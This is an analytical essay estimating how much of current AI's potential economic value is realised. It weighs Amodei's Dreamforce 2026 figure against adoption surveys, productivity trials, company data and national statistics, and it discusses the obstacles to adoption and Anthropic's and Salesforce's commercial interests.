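Depth is easier to measure by asking workers about their own jobs. Bick and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in total, in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those AI regularly helped with. The average worker did 4.7 of the ten tasks.

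In one study, AI use was "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks were done with AI by most of the workers who do them. The highest share was 61 percent, for reading documents for technical information. The share was zero for driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients.

The published distribution allows a rough estimate of depth:

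| Workers who use AI for the task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 25.7% |
| 10–20% | 31.2% |
| 20–30% | 21.6% |
| 30–40% | 10.5% |
| 40–50% | 8.1% |
| 50–60% | 2.7% |
| 60–70% | 0.1% |

If we take the middle of each band, workers regularly used AI for an average of about 20 percent of their main tasks. A little over 40 percent of workers used AI during this period, so those who did must have used it for nearly half of their main tasks on average.

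This measure can make AI use look deeper than it is, because it counts a task in full even if AI helps with only a small part of it. An accountant who asks a chatbot to explain one tax rule a week may truthfully say that AI regularly helps with tax returns. The measure can also make use look shallower than it is, because the list includes some tasks, such as driving, that today's AI systems for text and images can't do and that the definition of depth leaves out. The overstatement is probably larger, because the people who use AI at work mostly have desk jobs, where much of the work is suitable for AI.

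Bick and colleagues found that average weekly hours of AI use among people who use it for work were flat from November 2024 to May 2026. Total hours therefore grew mainly because more people started using it. Existing users may still have increased their hours, since beginners probably use AI less and pull the average down. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs.

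Hours are also becoming a worse measure of depth, because an agent can work for a long time after its user has turned to something else. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Non-technical staff would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced. Few companies are so well placed to use AI, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing what its products can do. Still, its staff use today's models, and they give AI far more work than someone who consults a chatbot a few times a day. By that standard, ordinary users are a long way from full depth.

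### Combining reach and depth

For American workers, a fair range for reach is 0.45 to 0.6. The lower figure is the survey result for all workers. The higher figure allows for workers whose jobs offer little for AI to do. If they made up a quarter of all workers and none of them used AI, reach among the rest would be 0.6. Weighting by value would also raise the figure, because AI use is highest in well-paid professions.

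For the world, 0.2 to 0.4 is more realistic. Microsoft's figures imply about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in developed countries. If each of them could gain five times as much money from AI as someone in a developing country, Microsoft's 17.8 percent would become about 22 percent. The upper figure assumes Microsoft's count misses about half of all users, as the comparison with the American survey suggests.

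Depth is much less certain, and 0.15 to 0.5 is about as narrow a range as the evidence allows. The top of the range comes from accepting workers' reports and counting every task that AI regularly helps with as fully covered. The bottom comes from assuming that, within those tasks, workers use AI for only 30 percent of the work it could help with. The 35 percent figure for computing in Anthropic's comparison falls between the two. No comparable survey of tasks exists for the world as a whole, so this report uses the American range for both groups.

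| Group | Reach | Depth | Reach × depth | With middling values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American workers | 0.45–0.6 | 0.15–0.5 | 7–30% | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% |
| Working-age people worldwide | 0.2–0.4 | 0.15–0.5 | 3–20% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |

For the world, reach and depth alone could therefore lower the realised share to between 5 and 10 percent, even if everyone who used AI got the full benefit from it. For American workers, they could do so only if depth is near the bottom of its range. With the middling values, Amodei's estimate would hold for American workers only if they got between one third and two thirds of the attainable benefit when they used AI. If people everywhere got half of that benefit, the realised share would be 7.5 percent for American workers and 4.5 percent for the world.

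## How much value has been gained so far

Gain per use is the hardest of the three factors to measure. Controlled trials show how much better people do with AI than without it, but rarely how much more they could have gained by using it well. The total benefit is easier to estimate, using company records and surveys of the time workers save.

### Trials on single tasks

The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reviews research up to March 2026 and finds that most trials show gains, ranging from modest to more than 50 percent. One of the newest is *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues. They paid 1,174 Argentine adults to solve a business problem and chose at random who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations,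 enough to move someone from the middle of their group to about the top tenth. More educated participants gained 0.83. The assistant closed about three quarters of the gap between the two groups, but most of the gap returned when participants did a later exercise without it.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Imas also describes, randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening supported by AI. With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under the usual procedure, with no rise in the rate of false alarms. A study that measured only time savings would have left out the extra cancers found. The trial tested specialised software for reading images, so it provides little evidence about general models such as Claude.

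The best-known negative result came from METR's 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers. They worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

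The slowdown result is out of date, because the trial tested the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4 percent less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new recruits.

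METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off people who disliked working without AI. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

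Neither trial measures gain per use, but the differences between users allow a rough estimate. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed data from the second trial and estimated an average speedup of 6 percent. The speedup was 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained the most. If everyone could match that developer, average gain per use would be about 0.24 (6 divided by 25). The true figure is probably higher, because the highest of 57 rough estimates is likely to be inflated by luck, and some developers' work suits AI better than others'.

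Skill at using AI makes a large difference to how much people gain from it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which participants taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. The model helped on average, but the benefit depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check its answers. Their grades and prior knowledge didn't predict the benefit. The least skilled users gained little or did worse than they would have without AI.

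Some gains also come with losses that appear later. Imas reports that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 software engineers an unfamiliar programming library to learn. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but scored 50 percent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for the others. An employer who looked only at the finished code would not see that they had learned less.

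### Companies

Many more companies use AI than report a profit from it. From 4 May to 8 June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at organisations of all sizes. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 percent of organisations using AI were expanding its use across the whole organisation, up from 38 percent a year earlier. But only 37 percent of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), about the same as in 2025. Just 6 percent both attributed at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and described its value as significant.

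Even 5 percent of EBIT can be a small gain. If a company earns $10 in EBIT on every $100 of sales and 5 percent of that comes from AI, the gain from AI is 50 cents per $100 of sales.

Profit is also only part of the benefit. When competing firms all cut their costs, they often cut their prices too, and the gain goes to customers. Workers may keep some of the time they save. In the same survey, 80 percent of respondents who used AI at work said it had made them more productive.

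Tinkoff and colleagues found more signs of value inside individual departments. About 40 percent of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management said it had lowered costs there, though mostly by 10 percent or less. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build the same thing with AI. The buyer's saving overstates the gain to the economy, because part of it is revenue the software seller lost.

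These answers are all opinions, mostly from senior staff. Of the roughly 1,500 people who answered the question about their own productivity, 72 percent were executives or senior managers. Such answers deserve some scepticism, because developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

Company records are more reliable. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software firm, which introduced an AI assistant to some of them before others, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Imas reports that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 to 15 percent. Less experienced agents gained 30 to 35 percent, while the best gained almost nothing, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly. This is good evidence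 about an early assistant in one kind of job, but few other jobs suit AI as well as this one, where the work consists of text and results are easy to count.

Salomé Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other executives at a wider range of firms, and used their answers about revenue to calculate the gain in labour productivity from AI. The gain for 2025 was about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services, and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives themselves thought the gain was considerably larger. They expected the effect to roughly double in 2026.

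Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official pay records for 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect. Two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had made no detectable difference to their earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Yet at firms that provided chatbots and training, 19 percent of workers said AI saved them more than an hour a day. The records don't include output, so these workers may have produced more for the same pay. About 8 percent of chatbot users said they had taken on entirely new tasks, which may have taken up some of the time saved.

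### Why national statistics can't isolate AI

Labour productivity in American nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That figure reflects everything that changed in those businesses over the year, and there is no comparable economy without AI to show how much of the rise came from AI.

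The quarterly figures are also erratic. Quartz (2026) reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, after the bureau revised its initial estimate of 0.8 percent. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives rates of 1.4 percent for the second quarter and 3.6 percent for the third. AI can't have caused swings of that size, because its use changes much more gradually.

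Several other things have raised productivity in the same period. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Their departure raises the average even if no remaining worker produces more per hour. A sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect.

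Investment in AI also makes the gains from using it harder to measure. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone benefits from the models that run in them, and *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) found that the investment boom was already affecting the GDP figures. More equipment per worker also raises labour productivity. Total factor productivity, which accounts for the amount of capital, grew by an average of 1.11 percent a year between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025, compared with a historical average of 1.23 percent, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*. AI may still have helped, since growth might have been slower without it.

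Preparation for AI may even show up as a loss in the statistics. When staff spend a month connecting an AI system to the company's records, their hours count immediately but the benefits come later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) describes how such investments can produce an initial slowdown.

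Comparing industries gives a better estimate of AI's effect, but doesn't isolate it. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth. AI use accounted for 19 percent of the differences in growth between industries, according to the Kansas City Fed (2026), which published the study. It accounted for only 3 percent of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Even the 19 percent may not be an effect of AI, because industries that were already growing fast may have adopted it sooner.

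Economists disagree about whether AI's effect is visible in the national figures yet. Imas came to think it was in March 2026, after the government revised the figures upwards. He reports that Jason Furman, a former White House economist, agrees. Furman calculated that productivity was 2.2 percent above the Congressional Budget Office's forecast from just before the pandemic. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a speech on monetary policy, gives only a 25 percent probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026.

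### Estimating AI's contribution from the time people save

A better way to isolate AI's effect is to ask workers how long their work would have taken without AI. In the quarterly Real-Time Population Survey, people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week say how many more hours they would have needed to get the same amount done. Someone who worked 40 hours and would have needed 42 has saved 5 percent. Workers who didn't use AI count as saving nothing.

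*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that AI saved 2.17 percent of all American working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.41 percent at the end of 2024. The figure barely changed between the first and second quarters of 2026.

The researchers estimate productivity gains by combining time savings with data on wages and hours in a standard model of how the economy produces output. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) converts savings of 1.4 percent of hours into a productivity gain of 1.1 percent. The gain is probably smaller than the savings because output also depends on buildings and machines, which don't increase when workers save time. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) updated the estimate to savings of 1.6 percent of hours, which implied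 a productivity gain of up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release, as Quality Digest reported.

In both cases, the productivity gain was about four fifths of the hours saved. Applying that ratio to the newest savings gives a gain of about 1.7 percent and implies that AI added about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth between late 2024 and mid-2026. That is a useful contribution, but too small to pick out from the quarterly swings. One round of new data and revisions from the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised average growth for the whole business cycle by 0.2 points, from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

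People's estimates of how much time they save may be too high, as they were in METR's first trial. Some of the time saved also isn't used to produce more. If an employee finishes a report early and goes for a walk, the employee is better off but the company's output is the same.

Other features of the survey make the estimate too low. Respondents report the time AI saves them on the same amount of work, which leaves out improvements in quality and work they would not have attempted without AI. The highest answer bracket is also only "more than four hours", so a programmer whose agents save 20 hours a week falls into the same bracket as an accountant who saves 5. This cap matters more as agents take on longer tasks, and could be one reason the figure has levelled off.

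The survey also gives a rough idea of how much time AI saves when workers use it. Workers used generative AI during 6.3 percent of their work hours and saved 2.2 percent of their work hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. They saved about 20 minutes for every hour they spent with AI, which cut the time for that work by about a quarter. Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude put the reduction at about 80 percent.

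Gain per use is about one third if people could achieve the full 80 percent saving, and nearly one half if failed attempts reduce the attainable saving to a little over 50 percent. Both fractions may be too low, because the 80 percent figure leaves out time spent later checking Claude's work. Combined with the middle values for reach and depth, they give a realised share of 5 to 7.5 percent for American workers and 3 to 4.5 percent for the world.

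### Calculating the realised share

The realised share can also be calculated without the three factors. The following is an illustration, not a reconstruction of Amodei's reasoning.

Suppose existing models could add 1.8 percent a year to American labour productivity for ten years, as Anthropic first estimated. Productivity would end up 19.5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (1.018¹⁰ = 1.195). If AI has added 1.3 percent so far, the realised share is 1.3 ÷ 19.5, or 6.7 percent. If it has added 1.7 percent, the newer figure, the share is 8.7 percent.

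Both results fall within Amodei's range, but other reasonable inputs give very different ones:

| Productivity gain so far | Potential of 0.7 points a year (7.2% in total) | 1.1 points (11.6%) | 1.8 points (19.5%) | 5 points (63%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 8% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 1.3% | 18% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| 1.7% | 24% | 15% | 9% | 3% |

The 0.6 percent in the top row is midway between the two figures that Baslandze and colleagues calculated for 2025. The potentials come from Anthropic's estimates. The lowest allows for both failures and bottlenecks, the next allows for failures only, and the highest includes very rare tasks.

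The share of AI's potential value now in use depends far more on the estimate of total potential than on the estimate of the gain so far, which can at most nearly triple the share. If AI has added 1.7 percent so far, its total potential must be between 17 and 34 percent for Amodei's 5 to 10 percent to be right. That would mean 1.6 to 3 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade.

The most credible estimate of the potential of autumn 2025's models is about 1 point a year, which adds up to 10.5 percent over the decade. The older survey-based gain would be 12 percent of that potential and the newer one 16 percent, both above Amodei's range. But Amodei was talking about the models of September 2026. If improvements since autumn 2025 had doubled the potential, the newer gain of 1.7 percent would be only 8 percent of it. If they had increased the potential by half, the share would be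 11 percent.

The result also depends on how accurately workers estimate the time they save. If they save only half as much as they think, every share based on the survey is twice as high as it should be. However, Anthropic's estimates of potential rely on Claude's guesses about time saved. If both sets of estimates are too high by a similar proportion, the errors largely cancel out when one is divided by the other.

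The calculation does not work with Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent over ten years, because a gain of 1.3 percent would put the realised share at nearly 200 percent. Acemoglu's figure is a forecast rather than a measure of potential, and it excludes gains from using more capital, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. Either workers greatly overstate the time they save or Acemoglu's forecast was too low. The executives' survey suggests that the forecast was too low, because it implies a labour productivity gain of about 0.6 percent in 2025 alone.

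In the national statistics, Furman found productivity 2.2 percent above its pre-pandemic forecast. If AI had caused the entire difference, that would still be only 11 percent of the potential 19.5 percent gain. AI's contribution could exceed 2.2 percent only if other changes since 2020, such as the pandemic, had held productivity back.

These calculations cover only paid work in the United States. The middle estimate of reach times depth is 9 percent worldwide, compared with 15 percent for American workers. If people elsewhere gain as much from each use as Americans do, an American share of 8.7 percent would correspond to about 5 percent worldwide.

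## Why use lags behind capability, and who sells the remedy

At Dreamforce, Amodei explained the low percentage by saying that few of the people who could benefit from AI understand what it can do. NoticiasNet also paraphrased him as saying that the technology had advanced faster than people and organisations could build it into their work. These are different problems. A good demonstration helps someone who doesn't know what AI can do, but a company that can't build AI into its work may still be unable to after everyone there has seen one.

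RT en Español reported that Amodei and Benioff agreed that many companies have barely started using AI and need help turning it into business benefits. Both men run companies that sell such help.

### What Amodei said earlier in 2026

Amodei had discussed slow adoption several times that year. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepted that some businesses would take years to adopt AI, but thought this would only delay its effects on jobs. He expected start-ups to help slow companies catch up or take their customers.

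On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February, Amodei described two steep curves, one for what AI models can do and another, trailing behind it, for their spread through the economy. He said the spread was faster than for any earlier technology but not instant. A programmer can start using Claude Code right away, for example, but large companies adopt it months later than start-ups because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and executives have to be persuaded to pay for it.

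*Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by May, Amodei was explaining AI's effect on jobs with Amdahl's law, a computer science principle that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI makes 90 percent of a job instant, the job goes ten times as fast, and further improvements to the automated part make it no faster. Similarly, if a company's legal department takes three weeks to approve a contract, the customer still waits three weeks even when AI drafts it in a minute.

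At the same event Amodei said "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies". Even so, the realised share can stay low indefinitely if potential and realised value follow curves like those he described in February. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's potential value triples every year and realised value follows the same path two years later. The realised share is then always one ninth, or about 11 percent. A low share can therefore come from fast improvement as easily as from slow adoption.

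### What holds companies back

The obstacle Amodei stressed is lack of knowledge. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this explanation in an experiment with Danish workers, described in *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024). They told some workers, chosen at random, how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their work. The information changed what these workers believed and intended to do, but had little effect on whether they went on to use ChatGPT. Many cited employer restrictions or said they would need training.

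This counts against the simplest version of Amodei's explanation but doesn't refute it. The workers who asked for training knew that the tool could save time, but not how to get it to do so. The experiment also tested an early chatbot. Agents can do much more, so people have more to learn about them.

Even a well-informed user gets little from a model that can't see the company's records. Claude may know a lot about sales technique but not what a particular customer ordered last month. In March 2026, Salesforce released Headless 360, a set of tools that let agents read and change the data its customers store with it. Many customers struggled to connect these tools to Claude, according to Patrick Stokes, a Salesforce president interviewed by Nuñez (2026) in *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude*. Each salesperson had to find the right MCP server (a program that gives an AI model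 access to outside data and software in a standard format), connect it, and make sure it respected the limits on what they were allowed to see.

Stokes had reason to dwell on this difficulty, since he was promoting a product that removes it, but the difficulty is hard to dispute. Anthropic's staff had already built themselves a working connection, which customers with the same model lacked. The two companies then turned that connection into the product.

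Connecting AI to the data does not change how the work is organised. *5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) describes a one-day workshop in which OSF Digital, a consultancy that installs Salesforce software, redesigned how a customer takes on new suppliers and had a working prototype by the evening. The next day, OSF told the customer's leaders that the new process could cut the time from 38 days to 18 in some areas. That is a projection by a firm that sells such projects, and nobody has reported the result in practice. But it illustrates how much of the gain can depend on reorganisation. If filling in forms took 4 of the 38 days and AI made it instant, the company would still need 34 days. Getting to 18 would mean removing steps or the waiting between them.

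Someone also has to check AI's output. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte would refund part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to the Australian government. Deloitte had used a language model in writing the report, which contained references to academic work that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Invented references look like real ones, so a reviewer has to look up every reference. If a report takes ten hours by hand, and AI drafts it in half an hour but checking takes five hours, AI saves 45 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

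Salesforce executives have become less confident that large language models are reliable, according to Holmes and McLaughlin's *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*. The company's main AI product, Agentforce, uses these models to automate work.

Training, data connections and reorganisation can all improve while the model stays the same, but the need for checking comes mostly from the model. Better procedures can reduce it, though some of it is permanent under the frozen-technology condition. The time this takes should be subtracted from the potential value when calculating Amodei's percentage.

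Legal and security approval adds further delay. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in early 2023 because it didn't want its data used to train another company's models. In the summer of 2024 it began to offer staff LLM Suite, an internal portal to OpenAI's models that kept the data under the bank's control. About 60,000 employees had access by that August, according to CNBC. The bank has one of the biggest technology budgets in the world, and its staff still waited about a year and a half. The wait had some justification, since a leak of customer data could have cost the bank more than it would have gained from an early start.

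Cost is the last obstacle, and a large one for heavy users. Benioff expected Salesforce to spend $300 million on Anthropic's tokens in 2026, nearly all of it on coding, according to The Next Web's *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year* (2026). Tokens are the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge for use. He wanted software that would send easy requests to smaller, cheaper models and only hard ones to the most capable models. A company that wants Claude inside its Salesforce system pays Salesforce for access to the data and Anthropic for the model. Benioff said that customers would also have to upgrade to Salesforce's Premium Edition, Cloud Wars reported.

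A high price can discourage use without wasting value. If running an agent on a task costs $50 in computing power and saves $30 of someone's time, it is right not to use the agent, and the task adds nothing to the potential net benefit. If the computing for the same task costs $10 but the two suppliers together charge $50, the price blocks a gain of $20.

### Why the benefits can arrive years after the investment

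Economists had a similar puzzle in the 1980s, when companies were buying many computers but productivity growth stayed low. The economic historian Paul David offered an answer from the history of electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

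The reason was that factories were laid out around steam engines. An engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power stood nearest the engine, and factories had several floors to keep the shafts short. Many owners who bought an electric motor at first used it to turn the existing shafts, which saved some coal but left everything else unchanged.

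The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build cheaper single-storey factories, and stop one machine for repair without stopping the rest. But few would demolish a sound building to get these benefits, so many waited until it wore out. Manufacturing productivity accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David found that the growth in electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

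An office that uses AI to write the same weekly report faster is like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old drive shaft. The bigger gain might come from dropping the report and letting managers query the data directly.

The J-curve in measured productivity can make such a delay look worse than it is. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson traced it to investment that national accounts mostly miss, such as training, procedures and clean data. Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a year. In the first year of its AI project, ten of them work only on preparing records and rewriting procedures, so the company makes 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the ten have built something valuable. The next year all 100 return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity jumps by 22 percent,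 which overstates the gain because the statistics never counted the investment behind it. The three economists estimated that counting such hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would make American total factor productivity 15.9 percent higher than the official figure at the end of 2017.

The J-curve helps to explain why AI is hard to find in the national productivity figures. It is less useful for explaining why so little of AI's potential value is realised, because the best estimate of realised value comes from asking workers how much time AI saves them, and they can report a saving whether or not the national accounts record the investment. The benefits of a reorganisation still under way haven't arrived yet, so they count as unused potential.

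David's history also gives less support to Amodei than it first seems to. Electrification gained momentum only after about 1914 to 1917, when the price of power from the utilities fell substantially. The delay before then came partly from owners' attachment to their old buildings and partly from the high price of electricity. The technology was getting better and cheaper the whole time, so an estimate made in 1900 of the potential of electric motors, assuming no further development, would have left out some of the gains of the 1920s.

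### The case that the models are the problem

Patel, the podcaster, has argued that talk of slow diffusion hides the models' shortcomings. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he disagreed with almost the same supposition Amodei would later make at Dreamforce, that existing systems would still transform the economy if AI progress stopped. Patel wrote that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of the models, and that stodgy managers had little to do with it.

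Patel found that the models couldn't learn on the job. He had spent about a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models did these tasks passably but didn't get better at them. A human editor might do no better in the first week, but after six months the editor knows what the audience likes and which mistakes the boss hates, and has found small ways to work faster. A model starts each session without that experience unless someone has written it down, and much of it is hard to write down. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes.

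If this is right, it undermines the usual way of estimating potential value. Anthropic and others divide jobs into tasks and estimate how much faster AI makes each one. But an hour-long task may depend on years of knowing the client, and a model that handles an isolated example well may fail on one from the middle of a long relationship. Adding up the tasks would then overstate what AI can do for the job.

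In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel also used hiring to argue that the models weren't good enough. Companies hire all the time, even though recruits are expensive, need months to settle in and sometimes turn out badly. An AI worker as capable as a person would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and the company could order a thousand more copies once one had proved itself. If the models were good enough, customers would be rushing to buy them, but AI companies earned a tiny fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars a year that employers pay the world's office workers.

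Amodei's percentage depends on how much value AI systems could deliver. If people get benefits worth 7 from systems believed to offer 100, the realised share is 7 percent. If the systems could deliver only 25, the share is 28 percent and most of the supposed gap doesn't exist.

In 2025 Patel predicted that AI would become far more valuable once models could learn on the job. On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he shortened his timetable. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He gave the speed of AI's advance in mathematics as a major reason for the change. The new timetable is about future models, which Amodei's estimate excludes, so someone could accept it and still think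 that the models of September 2026 lacked something most jobs need. But the year's advances weaken the 2025 argument as a description of the present, because it was about much less capable models.

The main reply to the hiring argument is that a capable recruit also needs access and context. An excellent accountant with no login, no ledgers and nobody to ask would produce very little, even after months. Companies can hire people quickly because they have long had contracts, background checks, passwords and managers, but they are still developing the equivalents for AI. Salesforce's tools for agents date only from March 2026, and the simple version for sales staff was in testing when Amodei spoke.

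Amodei also replied to Patel on the podcast in February that models can now take in so much text at once that reading can replace some learning on the job. He said a million tokens may hold as much as a person picks up in days of work. This argument is more convincing for programming, where most of what a newcomer needs is written in the code, than for a job like sales or nursing, where much of it is in people's heads.

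### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict low use, so more surveys of how many people use AI won't decide between them. Rising sales don't help much either, because models and adoption have been improving at the same time. A better test would change one and hold the other still:

| Observation | If organisations are slow | If models lack needed abilities |
|---|---|---|
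| Companies remove obstacles and keep the same model | Benefits rise a great deal | Benefits rise a little |
| Companies with good data access and training switch to a better model | Small gain at first | Large gain within weeks |
| New companies start with no old systems or procedures | They give AI far more work than older rivals | They reach much the same limit |
| Staff explain why they gave up using AI for a task | No access, permission or training | Wrong or inconsistent results |

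Researchers could run the test in the first row using the plugin that connects Claude to Salesforce. Millward cites the investment bank TD Cowen's figures of 40 customers in the private pilot and up to 1,000 in the open beta. If Salesforce gave access to a random half of the applicants and made the rest wait three months, researchers could compare the two groups' sales and hours worked while both used the same model. Without random selection, the comparison would be unreliable because the companies that sign up first are probably the keenest and best prepared.

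Some of the evidence fits both accounts. According to Millward, Morgan Stanley concluded from what Salesforce's partners told it that only a high single-digit percentage of customers had actively scaled up Agentforce. The rest may have been held up by untidy data, or they may have tried the agents and found them unreliable.

Comparisons between people who do similar work with the same model are more informative, because the model can't be the cause of the difference. In METR's second trial, the developer who gained most from AI had an estimated speedup several times the average. Anthropic's non-technical staff give agents far more work than most office workers do, using models that were mostly on sale to everyone. Luck and differences in the work explain some of this, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it, so a good part of the gap in office work probably does come from slow adoption.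 But where even expert users with full access don't hand work over, the models are the more likely obstacle, and it would be wrong to count that work as unused potential.

### What Anthropic and Salesforce stand to gain

The first product of the Claudeforce partnership, announced about three weeks before Dreamforce, is Salesforce in Claude. It has 37 prebuilt sales skills, written instructions that Claude follows for tasks such as preparing for a meeting or judging whether a deal is in trouble. An administrator connects the system once for the whole company. Claude can then read and update customer records, but only those the salesperson using it is allowed to see. Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude* announced the beta on 15 September, the day Amodei gave his estimate on stage.

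Anthropic was also a supplier and a customer of Salesforce when Benioff interviewed Amodei, and Salesforce's investment arm, Salesforce Ventures, had a stake in it. Claude is the default model in Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, and Anthropic uses both Slack and Salesforce's CRM software, according to Salesforce (2026). Salesforce also plans to give Claude to all its developers and office staff.

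The estimate suited both Amodei and Benioff because it implied that the business customers in the audience had yet to use at least 90 percent of the value of a product they could already buy. It would also appeal to investors, and ABC7 San Francisco reported that Anthropic was expected to offer its shares to the public in the coming months. Benioff had made a similar point a year earlier at Dreamforce 2025, where he contrasted consumers' quick adoption of chatbots with the slower pace of businesses, Fortune (2025) reported. At the same conference, Salesforce raised its sales forecasts on the strength of Agentforce.

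Like the number, the explanation was commercially convenient. If slow adoption is the problem, customers should buy connections, training and advice, all of which Salesforce and its partners sell. Customers might do better to wait if the models lack the abilities they need.

The companies' own adoption figures need the same caution. According to RT en Español, Benioff said that about 7,000 Salesforce employees used internal tools connected to Anthropic's technology. Salesforce had roughly 76,000 employees in early 2025, so that would be about 9 percent of the staff. The figure doesn't measure how much of their work these employees give to the tools or what they gain.

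Salesforce also says that Slackbot, its Claude-powered assistant, saves its employees 8.1 million hours a year. Spread over 7,000 people, that would be nearly 1,160 hours each, more than half of a normal working year. Either the two figures cover different groups or the estimate of hours is far too high. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* (Millward, 2026) reports that Benioff also told investors that agents' use of Salesforce applications had risen sixfold. This figure counts requests sent by software, and it can overstate how much work agents do because an agent can send dozens of requests to complete one small job.

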